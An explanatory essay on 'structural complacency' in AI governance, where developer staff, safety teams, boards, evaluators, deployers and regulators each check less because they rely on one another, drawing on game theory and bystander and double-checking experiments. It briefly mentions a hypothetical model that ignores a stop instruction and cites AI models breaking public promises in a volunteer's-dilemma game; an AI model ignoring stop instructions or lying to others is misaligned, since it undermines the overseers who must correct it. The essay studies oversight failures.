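# Structural complacency in AI governance: when each safety layer relies on the others

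## What structural complacency means and which layers it concerns

Structural complacency occurs when each safety layer checks less, or does not intervene, because it expects another layer to act. A layer is any person or body that others count on to catch a serious problem with an AI system: the staff who build it, the company's safety team, its leadership and board, outside evaluators, the organisations that use the system, and regulators. AI governance depends on having several such layers, but their number overstates the protection if each relies on the others.

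For example, a law firm might let its lawyers draft documents with a generative AI tool. Its AI committee meets every couple of months and assumes that the IT department vets each tool before anyone uses it. The IT department does vet the tool for security and compatibility with the firm's systems, but leaves the accuracy of the drafts to the committee and the lawyers. The lawyers know that IT has cleared the tool and the committee has discussed it, so they read its drafts less closely than they would read a trainee's, and an invented citation ends up in a court filing.

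The firm is imaginary, but its answers are typical according to Slaw's *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility* (2026), a column in a Canadian legal magazine. Over several months, the columnist asked senior managers, lawyers and executives who was responsible for AI risk, and kept hearing "We have a committee", "IT says it's fine" and "We trust our people to use it responsibly". Each answer is reasonable, but committee members have full workloads and a mandate to deliberate, IT clears only the technical risk, and trust leaves each employee to work out how to verify what the tool produces. The evidence is thin, since the columnist gives no count of organisations and used generative AI in preparing the piece. The columnist also spoke mostly to people near the top, so what the lawyers assume in the example is a guess. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*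 (2025) describes a similar arrangement, with oversight divided among strategy, risk, legal and engineering teams and often no single route for escalating a high-risk project. This establishes a gap in ownership, but not whether anyone checked less because of it.

### Older names for related problems

"Structural complacency" is not an established research term, and the word "complacency" itself has critics. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an aviation safety reference, defines it as self-satisfaction coupled with unawareness of danger, but notes the objection that the word lacks a precise meaning and gives an illusion of understanding what causes risks. The objection is valid when investigators infer a state of mind from the fact that an accident happened. Structural complacency is narrower because it consists of a particular expectation and a particular drop in effort, and an investigator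 can look for both. It also doesn't require anyone to feel satisfied, since a worried engineer may still leave a problem to the safety team.

The sense of "diffusion of responsibility" relevant to structural complacency is the psychological one, in which each person feels less duty to act as more people share that duty. It is a standard explanation for the bystander effect, in which people are less ready to help when others are present. Theorists of decision-making sometimes use the same phrase to describe who is answerable for an outcome, rather than how strongly people feel beforehand that they must act. In an example from *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), two factories both pollute and the fish die, although either factory could have saved them by not polluting. Both are therefore responsible, and each can blame the other.

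The third term is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in 1980 in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, writing about government. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he extended the argument to companies and rejected the familiar excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will." If that excuse cleared one person, it would clear all the others too, and no one would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, supposing no other sufficient action was present, so the existence of a willing substitute excuses no one.

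Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, extended the problem to computing in 1996. She also co-wrote *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which applied it to machine learning. One group chooses the data and defines the task, another selects and trains a model, and another monitors it in use. Many teams also start from a model that another company trained, which is already the product of many hands. A biased result could come from any of these stages. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing its source as a solvable technical challenge. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, are more pessimistic. From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they conclude that some configurations of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable until the configuration itself changes.

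The problem of many hands is mainly about assigning blame after a harm, while structural complacency is about the effort people make to prevent one. Either can occur without the other. A dozen teams can all test thoroughly and still release a system whose failure nobody can trace to a particular team, and two teams with clearly separate duties can each leave the same test to the other. But incentives link the two problems. Thompson argues that misdirected responsibility weakens the incentives to act responsibly, and people who don't expect to be held responsible for an outcome have less reason to look for problems in advance.

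### The layers around a frontier model

The law firm is at the far end of a chain that starts with a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The first layer is the developer's staff. Engineers and researchers see the model directly, including raw test results and odd behaviour that may never reach a report. They can delay their own work and raise an alarm, but an individual can rarely stop a release. Each of them also knows only part of the process and trusts colleagues for the rest.

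The next layer is the safety team, which tests for dangerous abilities and judges whether the safeguards are adequate. Developers usually describe its role in a safety framework, their published rules for testing models and deciding when they are safe enough to use or release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the group works from internal reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, so its view depends on the people who write those reports. The group can advise against a release but cannot block it. A company can also reorganize this layer at will. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, reports that in August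 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups.

Leadership can stop a release outright. At OpenAI, it approves or rejects the advisory group's recommendations. Executives see things that testers do not, such as revenue and competitors' plans, but they learn most of what they know about the model from the teams below them. OpenAI's board oversees those decisions through a Safety and Security Committee, and in 2024 Jay Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that this committee can delay a launch over safety concerns. At Anthropic, if the company wants to go ahead partly on the grounds that its model adds little to existing risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Directors meet at intervals and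 depend heavily on what management brings them.

An outside evaluator is a body other than the developer that tests a model or audits the developer's safety practices. It can examine only what the developer gives it access to, and it can usually only report what it finds. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company aims to have credible independent parties review its risk reports. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, recommendations from external experts inform the case for accepting a risk, "as available and appropriate". In both arrangements, the company still makes the release decision.

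Deployers are organisations, such as the law firm, that build a product or service on a model or use one in their work. They see real people using the system for real tasks, which no laboratory test can fully reproduce. They can refuse a model, restrict it or withdraw their own product. But they know the model mainly through the developer's documentation, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that an update to a base model can introduce new errors into a deployer's product without the deployer knowing or being able to reverse the change. The European Union's AI Act still relies on this layer. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act assumes that downstream firms can use the assurances and disclosures they receive from upstream to identify and manage risks.

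Only regulators can write binding rules and punish breaches, but they are the layer furthest from the model. Much of what they learn comes through the companies. OpenAI, for example, triages and investigates possible safety incidents and analyses whether the law requires a report. Information sometimes travels the other way. OpenAI lists notification by regulators or the press among the ways it might first hear of an incident.

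So most of the layers beyond the staff rely on material the developer produced, and the power to stop a model is held mainly by people who did not test it. Some of this reliance is unavoidable, because a board cannot rerun every evaluation.

Having many responsible parties is not necessarily a bad design. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate, on a five-point scale, how responsible each kind of actor is for addressing 24 AI risks. General-purpose developers and governance bodies both received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, and deployers, among others, received moderate to high ratings for many of them. Saeri and colleagues suggest that each party may add its own safeguard, which engineers call defence in depth, or that shared responsibility may leave nobody responsible, an "accountability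 sink". The survey cannot show which happens, because the experts rated who ought to act, not how much anyone does.

### A three-part test

Settling it for a particular case means showing three things about a layer:

1. It could have acted.
2. It expected another layer to act.
3. It did less for that reason.

The first condition requires both information and authority. People with what Nguyen and colleagues call "nominal responsibility" fail it because they are formally responsible but lack any real power to intervene. A deployer whose supplier changed the model without notice also fails it, because the deployer had poor information.

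The timing of the evidence matters a great deal for the second condition. A company that points to its supplier after an accident may not have thought about the supplier at all beforehand. Nguyen and colleagues rightly code this kind of blame deflection separately from the diffusion of accountability within and between organisations. Meeting minutes, internal messages and contracts written before the failure are much better evidence of what people expected than what they say once lawyers are involved.

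The third condition is the hardest to establish. A safety team might count on an outside evaluator and still run every test it would have run alone. Or it might skip a test because of a deadline, and would have skipped it even without an evaluator. An experimenter can vary whether a second checker exists and measure the difference in effort. Someone studying a real company can seldom make that comparison, though measuring how one layer's effort changed after another layer was added or removed would come close.

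The law firm's lawyers meet all three conditions. They could have looked up the citation, they thought others had vetted the tool, and they read less carefully as a result. The committee also meets them if it had the authority to order an accuracy check and held off because IT had cleared the tool. The IT department probably does not, since it wasn't competent to judge legal citations. If it was at fault, it was for letting "cleared" imply more than it had checked.

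Reliance that meets the test can still be reasonable. The lawyers were also right to rely on IT to encrypt client files. Reliance becomes dangerous when the other layer does not do the check, or does a narrower one than everyone assumes.

### Four explanations that look similar

Many safety failures don't involve one layer expecting another to step in, and they need different remedies. The most common other cause is knowing neglect under commercial pressure, where people see the risk and accept it to save time or money. Thompson's account of the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico includes several possible examples. Managers approved riskier pipes and casings than the company's own standards allowed, and supervisors ignored early warnings that the blowout preventer might fail. The official commission found that many such decisions clearly saved the companies time and money, "whether purposeful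 or not", so it remains partly unclear how far the neglect was knowing.

AI offers a clearer case of deliberate choice. In February 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Anthropic's policy describes a collective action problem in which, if one developer pauses and others go on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That reasoning is disputable, but Anthropic weakened its commitment because it feared that other developers would not hold back, which is the opposite of complacency. The natural remedies for this kind of neglect change the incentives through liability, fines or rules that bind every competitor. Making one person responsible for the risk helps little if that person faces the same deadline.

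Normalization of deviance means coming to treat warning signs as normal, typically because nothing bad followed the last time. It can happen inside a single team that isn't considering any other layer. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2016) cites John Banja's list of seven contributing factors from health care, including inefficient rules, workers who are afraid to speak up and leaders who dilute findings. The list does not include a belief that somebody else will catch the problem. A threshold that the team sets before it sees the results helps, as does protection for people who report departures from it.

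In regulatory capture, the regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to police. The American agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 spill had officials with close ties to oil companies, and it also had the job of promoting drilling. These conflicts of interest can explain its leniency without assuming that it expected anyone else to check. The government responded by splitting the agency into three, which addresses the conflict of interest. Thompson also notes that several agencies shared oversight of drilling, that none had overall authority, and that this arrangement probably contributed to the disaster. Structural complacency may well have been at work among them, alongside capture, but his account does not show that any agency held back because of another. If structural complacency was present, splitting an agency could make it worse unless each new agency has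 a precisely defined task.

The last of the four is a person's over-trust in an automated system. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes growing evidence that people who use AI in decisions feel less responsible for the consequences. These people trust a tool, whereas structural complacency involves trusting another person or body with a duty to check. The law firm could easily have both problems. A lawyer who skims a draft because the prose is fluent and confident is over-trusting the machine and needs training or a tool that flags unverified citations, while one who skims it because IT approved the software needs IT to explain exactly what it tested.

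## Why it can be rational to leave a problem to someone else

When any one of several parties could fix a problem that threatens them all, and fixing it takes time or money, each is best off if another does the work. The people running a safety layer may therefore leave a problem to others without being lazy or careless. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a game and connects it with diffusion of responsibility.

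### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose five teams at an AI company notice that a new model sometimes ignores an instruction to stop. Any of them could spend a week finding the cause, and the fix would benefit all five. More generally, each of n parties gains b if at least one of them acts, and nothing otherwise. Each party that acts loses c, which is less than b.

A team on its own would investigate, because b − c is more than nothing. In a group, its best choice depends on the others. It should stay out if somebody else is sure to act, and act if nobody else will. When the teams are alike and can't coordinate, the usual prediction is a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which every party acts with the same probability and none could do better by changing its own. The probability follows in a few steps:

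1. Let q be the probability that any given party stays passive.
2. A party that acts gets b − c for certain.
3. A party that stays passive gets b unless all n − 1 others stay passive too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). Its expected gain is b × (1 − q^(n−1)).
4. A party will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to it. Setting b − c equal to b × (1 − q^(n−1)) gives q^(n−1) = c/b.
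5. Each party therefore stays passive with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and all n stay passive with probability q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If acting costs a fifth of what each party gains, so that c/b = 0.2, the results are:

| Number of parties | Each stays passive | Nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |
| 100 | 98% | 20% |

The last column rises because of step 4. The chance that all of one party's colleagues stay passive must equal c/b, here 20%, however many parties there are. As parties are added, the chance that this party also stays passive rises from 20% towards 100%, so the chance that nobody acts rises from 4% towards 20%. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, likewise argues that adding backup staff can make a system less reliable because of free riding.

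The extra teams don't make anyone better off, either. Each party's expected gain is still b − c, the same as if it did the job alone, because the risk that nobody acts cancels out the benefit of sharing the work.

The failure rate never exceeds c/b, but b includes only what the party itself gains, so the rate can be high even when c is small compared with the total harm prevented. An engineer who reports a danger, for example, may be risking a promotion to prevent harm that would fall mostly on strangers, so c/b could be close to 1. If c is greater than b, the engineer would keep quiet even as the only witness, and neglect or fear, rather than reliance on anyone else, would explain the silence.

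### What changes when one party is responsible

The game also has n equilibria in which exactly one party acts and the rest do nothing. Suppose the company names its evaluation team as responsible for problems like the one the five teams noticed. The other four expect the evaluation team to investigate, so they stay out. The evaluation team expects them to stay out, so it gets b − c if it investigates and nothing if it doesn't, and it investigates. No team could gain by acting differently. The chance of failure falls from 13% to zero, and the company runs one investigation instead of an average of 1.7.

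This works without any threat of punishment, because the announcement only settles which equilibrium everyone expects. But every team has to know about the announcement, and the evaluation team must be able to do the work and be better off for doing it. The arrangement also has no backup if the evaluation team is overloaded or makes a mistake, because the other four teams have stopped looking.

### What people do in experiments

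Laboratory evidence goes against the prediction that larger groups fail more often. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once for money. One volunteer was enough to earn everyone in the group 10 euros, and volunteering cost either 5 or 8 euros. At the lower cost, 31% volunteered in groups of three, almost exactly as predicted. In groups of 15 the formula predicts about 5%, but 20% volunteered, and the rate was still 21% in a group of 103. The formula also predicts that about half of the 15-person groups would have no volunteer at that cost, but all six had at least one. The only groups that failed were groups of three. A third of them had no volunteer at the lower cost, and 59% had none at the higher cost. The evidence for very large groups is limited because the experiment had only one group of about 100 at each cost.

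In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had people play the game repeatedly in groups of 2 to 12. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer at all. *Application*, a chapter of an online statistics book, fits a model to their data. In that model, the rate of volunteering falls from 67% in pairs to 20% in groups of twelve. At those rates, about 11% of pairs and 7% of groups of twelve would have no volunteer, whereas the equilibrium formula predicts a rise from 6% to 22%.

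Goeree and colleagues attribute the difference partly to noise. People usually, but not always, pick the better option, so in a large group a few will act when a strict calculation would have them wait. The other explanation is that people differ, whereas the model assumes they are alike. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, told each group that one member had missed out on a $10 bonus and that any of the others could give up $1 or $4 to help. Between 15% and 36% of people volunteered at the first possible instant, depending on the cost and on whether helpers got public recognition, apparently because they wanted to be the one who helped. Between 17% and 42% wouldn't help even when nobody else could. If a fifth of people are keen to be the one who helps, 64% of pairs will have no such person, compared with only 11% of groups of ten.

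I would be wary of taking much comfort from this for AI.

A frontier model has about half a dozen safety layers around it, which is closer in size to the small groups that failed than to the large ones that didn't. A company's staff also isn't a random sample. If the people who are keen to raise problems tend to leave, hiring more people who are less keen won't replace them.

A group that eventually acts can still act too late. *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) reports an experiment in which a "victim" started with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander gave up 4 points to stop the loss. Of the bystanders who were alone, 61% chose to help immediately, compared with 18% of those in groups of two and 11% of those in groups of four. Most of the drop came from people waiting rather than refusing to help, which Campos-Mercade takes as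 a sign that they hoped someone else would go first. People who simply felt less responsible would have had no reason to help later.

The share of victims who eventually got help still rose from 75% with one bystander to 98% with four, but the share who got it at once fell from 61% to 34%. A larger group is better when harm builds up slowly. But if a company is about to release a dangerous model, an objection that arrives a week later may be useless.

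*Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) reports the test closest to ordinary work. More than 2,000 online workers rated forum comments for hate speech and could then volunteer for a second round. When the bonus for that round depended only on their own choice, 68% volunteered. When one volunteer would earn the bonus for the whole team, 53% did, with no significant difference between teams of 3, 30 and 300. In a follow-up where workers learned that nobody would use the extra ratings, volunteering did fall with team size, from 72% in teams of 3 to 55% in teams of 30.

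So the presence of colleagues reduced effort, as structural complacency would require, but adding more of them to a useful task did not reduce it further. The workers' beliefs fit the theory less well. Those who thought a teammate would probably volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, perhaps because they didn't want to look selfish. Hillenbrand and colleagues didn't vary those beliefs experimentally, so the link may have another cause. Still, someone who expects a colleague to act isn't necessarily doing less.

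### When one party's effort is not enough

The volunteer's dilemma fits tasks that one party can complete for everyone. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) compares this "best shot" case with two others, following a distinction that the economist Jack Hirshleifer drew in 1983. In Varian's version, parties choose how much effort to make. Safety depends on the highest individual effort in the best-shot case, and on the sum of all efforts or the lowest effort in the other two.

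Reporting a flaw to a model's developer is close to a best-effort task, since one good report is enough. Finding a dangerous ability before release is also close to one, as long as the finding stops the release. Varian predicts that only the party with the most to gain relative to its costs will do such a task.

Searching for ways around a model's safeguards is roughly additive, because every hour anyone spends adds to what is known. Each party wants the total hours to increase until the resources it would spend on another hour outweigh the benefit to it. The party that benefits most relative to the resources it must spend wants the largest total, so it does all the work and the others do none. If more identical parties join, the total stays the same, although more people would now benefit from a larger one. The work may also fall to the wrong party, if another could have done it with fewer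 resources.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to spending on AI safety worldwide. A company pays for its own precautions but can't capture all the benefits, so it may underinvest and rely on what others spend. The exception is a "privileged group" of actors who gain enough from safety to provide it whatever others do. Powerful states might play that role, though Blomquist and colleagues warn that acting separately could also intensify a race between them.

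A model's weights are the files that contain what it learned in training. When several companies hold copies, the weakest effort to protect them matters most, because a thief can go to the company with the worst security. Free riding makes little sense here, since one company's excellent security can't make up for another's poor security. Varian finds that the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of reliability for everyone, and that this level falls as more parties join and the lowest ratio drops.

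Releasing a dangerous model can have the same structure even if every developer means well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the chance that someone does harm by mistake rises as more well-meaning parties act independently on imperfect knowledge. If one of ten developers wrongly concludes that a release is safe, the caution of the other nine does little to prevent the harm.

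Relying on others is therefore rational only for some tasks. It is a mistake when the outcome depends on the weakest effort, as when a cloud provider neglects the security of its copy of a model because the developer guards the original well. Naming one responsible party also works less well for these tasks. When the outcome depends on the sum of efforts, Varian recommends fining whoever could have reduced the risk at the lowest cost. When it depends on the weakest effort, every party needs a standard of care, with liability for falling below it.

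### Layers that take turns, talk and face uncertainty

In the basic game everyone chooses at once, but real layers usually act in turn. If each layer can see whether an earlier one has acted, the last will act when nobody else has, since b − c is better than nothing. The earlier layers can foresee this and leave the job to it. In theory the problem always gets solved, but by the last layer. In AI governance that tends to be a deployer or a regulator, who knows less about the model than the developer does and may be unable to tell whether an earlier layer ran the check.

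When parties can choose how much effort to make, acting in turn can also reduce their total effort. Varian shows that the first party may do nothing and leave a less motivated party to supply the small amount it wants. It is best for the party with less at stake to go first, so that the one with more at stake can't leave the work to it.

Talking should help if one party offers to do the job and keeps its word, but that party can back out without penalty. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), nine AI models played the volunteer's dilemma with public promises in groups of 3 to 10, and their average lying rate stayed between 35% and 41% at every group size. Companies may well keep their word more often, because they have contracts and reputations to protect.

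The basic game also assumes that everyone knows there is a problem. If the five teams think there is only a 50% chance that the odd behaviour is a real fault, an investigation is worth half as much to them. That doubles the effective c/b to 0.4 and raises the chance that nobody investigates from 13% to 32%. If they put the chance of a real fault below 20%, even a team working alone wouldn't investigate. Uncertainty about the other parties can instead make it more likely that someone acts. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) models people who dislike unknown odds to some extent, and in that model a large enough group is certain to include someone who acts.

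### Silence and rare failures

Safety layers that rely on each other can also fail when no one is trying to save effort. For example, people may take others' silence as evidence that all is well. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it arises in ambiguous situations, where people look to others' reactions to judge whether anything is wrong. Campos-Mercade excluded it from the experiment by showing bystanders exactly what the victim stood to lose. The stakes are rarely that clear when an AI model produces a strange test result.

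The absence of a reported fault is good evidence of safety only if someone looked for one. Suppose a board thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious fault, and its safety team would find such a fault 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the team looks and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If it never looks, the chance is still 10%. Suppose also that an equally capable outside evaluator sees the team's clean result and skips its own test. If the board counts this as a second independent clean result, it will put the chance at about 0.4%. The chance is still about 2%, so the board underestimates the risk by a factor of about five, even though nobody acted selfishly.

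People can also lose vigilance because failures are rare. *Valley of Dangerous Complacency*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, illustrates this with a self-driving car. If the car makes the right decision 99% of the time, the driver has to grab the wheel every day and stays alert. At 99.99%, the driver has to step in only one day in a hundred, gets out of practice and crashes within a few months. A more reliable system can therefore be more dangerous than a less reliable one. Similarly, a board that has read thirty clean reports from a competent safety team might stop asking questions because it expects the team to have caught anything serious.

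The conclusion of the car thought experiment holds only under demanding conditions. Going from 99% to 99.99% cuts the car's errors a hundredfold, so crashes become more common only if the driver's miss rate rises more than a hundredfold. That is possible only if the driver originally missed fewer than one error in a hundred, and few boards are that good at catching a safety team's mistakes. If a board catches at most a third of them, halving the team's mistakes would still reduce failures, even if the board stopped looking. The greater danger comes later, if the safety team loses staff or time and the board keeps trusting the team's old record.

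## Experiments on checking when others also check

In the volunteer's dilemma, people know how much harm a problem does and how much solving it would help. Safety staff usually have to notice the problem first and then decide whether dealing with it is their job. Psychologists have studied that situation since the 1960s, first with staged emergencies and later with inspection work, which is closer to what safety layers do.

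### Bystanders in an emergency

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had New York University students discuss college life over an intercom, each alone in a room. One speaker mentioned being prone to seizures, and later began to choke and plead for help. Every voice except the student's own was a recording, and the student could not find out what anyone else was doing. The researchers varied how many other people the student believed were listening.

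| Other listeners | Students tested | Reported the seizure before it ended | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who seemed to be the only listener reported the seizure eventually. Of those who thought four others were listening, 38% never did.

The students who stayed in their rooms weren't indifferent. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought they were still undecided, rather than resolved to leave the matter to someone else. A bystander in a group shares both the responsibility and any later blame, and may also assume that somebody is already helping. Only that assumption would count as structural complacency, and the experiment can't separate its effect from those of shared responsibility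 and blame. The students said the other listeners hadn't affected what they did. In one variation, the other listener was supposedly a premedical student who had worked in an emergency ward. If people leave emergencies to whoever is best qualified, this should have reduced reporting, but all five students in that group reported the seizure, though five is too few to support a conclusion.

Later experiments have mostly confirmed the drop in individual helping. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. By a common conversion, that would lower a 50% chance of helping to about 35%. The effect was weaker when the bystanders knew each other and when the situation was clearly dangerous, probably because people recognise such emergencies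 faster.

In an earlier experiment by Fischer, having company reduced helping much less when the danger was greater. The British Psychological Society reported that participants saw a man become violent and had the chance to help a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. Early warnings about an AI model are probably more like the less dangerous case, since a strange test result rarely looks like an emergency.

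### Why someone usually helps anyway

As with the larger groups in the volunteer's dilemma experiments, the chance that someone acts doesn't necessarily fall when each person becomes less likely to act. If n bystanders decide independently and each helps with probability P, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)^n. Darley and Latané used this formula to estimate how hypothetical groups would have behaved. With the rates of helping by the end of the seizure, the victim's chance of getting help is 85% with one bystander, 86% with two and 84% with five, so the extra people almost exactly make up for each person's lower willingness to help.

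The larger groups were slower, though. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone bystanders had gone for help, but nobody who believed four others were listening had done so. Campos-Mercade's bystanders showed the same delay.

Real emergencies also tend to attract at least one helper. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, sometimes with only a calming gesture. On average, 16 people were present and about four intervened. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would step in by about 10%.

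If 16 bystanders acted independently, each would need only a 14% chance of intervening for someone to help in 91% of conflicts. Each bystander actually intervened roughly 23% of the time, which would imply help in more than 98% of conflicts if they acted independently. Part of the shortfall must come from the conflicts that few people saw. Bystanders probably also respond to the same cues, so that one conflict attracts several helpers and another attracts none. The same calculation will overstate the protection from several safety layers if they all tend to miss the same problems.

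The footage doesn't refute the laboratory results, because it can't show what each bystander would have done alone. It also covers open conflict in the street, where anyone can see that something is wrong.

### Two people monitoring the same machine

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task as part of a team than alone. Dietrich Manzey's group at the Technical University of Berlin has looked for it in a simulated chemical plant control room, where participants do two other jobs while checking an automated system's decisions. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) tested 46 people. Those who believed that a crewmate was monitoring the same system checked it less often than those working alone, and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. The drop was smaller when people expected feedback on their individual performance.

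*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) also measured what two people achieved together. The 36 participants could check up to 144 of the system's decisions in about 48 minutes. People working alone fully checked 112 on average, while people with a partner checked 85. Together, the two partners covered 125. If two people had each checked as many decisions as the solo operators, and had chosen them independently, they would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore removed around half of the expected benefit of a second person.

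The remaining benefit wasn't statistically significant, although an experiment this small could easily miss a real one. As the session went on, people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners slightly less, so the problem might grow over a full working day. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured skipped checks rather than missed faults.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people who had a partner and expected only the team's result to count found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the two partners did no better than one person. When partners instead expected individual feedback after the session, each performed about as well as someone working alone, and the pair did better than one person.

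This casts some doubt on reliance as a complete explanation. Partners who expected feedback had just as much reason to think a colleague would catch a failure, yet they kept checking. People seem to reduce effort when a colleague can cover for them and nobody will find out who missed what.

### Whether the second checker knows the first result

Many safety checks happen in sequence. In an independent second check, the second person works without seeing the first person's result. In an informed one, which hospital researchers call "primed", the second person knows that result or receives other information that could influence the check.

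*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) compared inspection with and without sight of a partner's work. Participants searched 320 mammogram-like images for a rare letter E hidden among noise and similar letters. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. In the first experiment, with 60 people, second inspectors saw none of their partner's work. In the second, with 57 people, they saw marks they believed were their partner's. A script actually placed the marks, correctly for the first three-quarters of the images, and then stopped marking.

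| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent check: targets found, out of 9 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Informed check: targets found after the marks stopped, out of 9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Informed check: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Informed check: false alarms in the whole session | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

People showed no sign of loafing when they checked independently. Pairs found 71% of the targets, and people working alone found 40%. The informed second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. Much of the gap came from first inspectors taking longer, perhaps because they knew a partner would see their marks.

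Pairs did well in both experiments, although the partners weren't really connected. Cymek combined the scores of people who had worked separately, so one partner couldn't lower a pair's score by talking the other out of a correct finding.

An informed second check can evidently work, and the earlier studies that Cymek reviews give some idea of when it doesn't. Cymek and Manzey had previously run a similar comparison in which people also had two other tasks. Second inspectors who saw that the first check was almost faultless cut back substantially on their own checking, while those who couldn't see the first check did not. In a study of document checking, second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. In a study of materials testing, telling second inspectors that their colleague was highly experienced made no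 difference, since they could see the colleague missing a third of the flaws.

So second checkers seem to respond more to a colleague's actual record than to reputation. Their effort fell when they had good reason to expect the first checker to succeed, which is better evidence for the expectation in the three-part test than the bystander experiments are. The finding also supports the worry that a board may stop questioning a safety team with an excellent record.

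### When the first checker is a machine

In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 participants looked for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. About half worked alone, and the rest received boards on which an industrial robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The marks were complete for the first three-quarters of the session, but after that five defects were left unmarked. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of these, while people working after the robot found 3.3.

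The two groups uncovered about the same area of each image, took about the same time and gave similar ratings of their effort and sense of responsibility. The researchers suggest that people working with the robot looked at the defects without properly taking them in. If so, a company that logs how long its reviewers spend on each case could miss the problem.

The result is fragile. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The participants were also students who knew they were in an experiment. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Onnasch says the loss of motivation tends to be much greater on long, routine shifts with little feedback, but Cymek says researchers still need to test their assumptions with skilled workers in real workplaces.

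Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues describe a similar risk in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, where people follow an AI system's recommendations without engaging with them. Someone who reads an AI agent's logs after an automated monitor has flagged the suspicious parts is in much the same position as the circuit-board inspector. Strictly, this is over-trust in a tool. It becomes structural complacency if the person also skims the logs because another team is supposed to have validated the monitor.

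### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have relied on second checks for decades, particularly for children's medicines. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A separate reviewer, who didn't know which doses had been double-checked, then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

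Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did an independent check for 1% of these, a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the other 6.5%. Anyone auditing only whether a second nurse had taken part would have concluded that the policy was working well.

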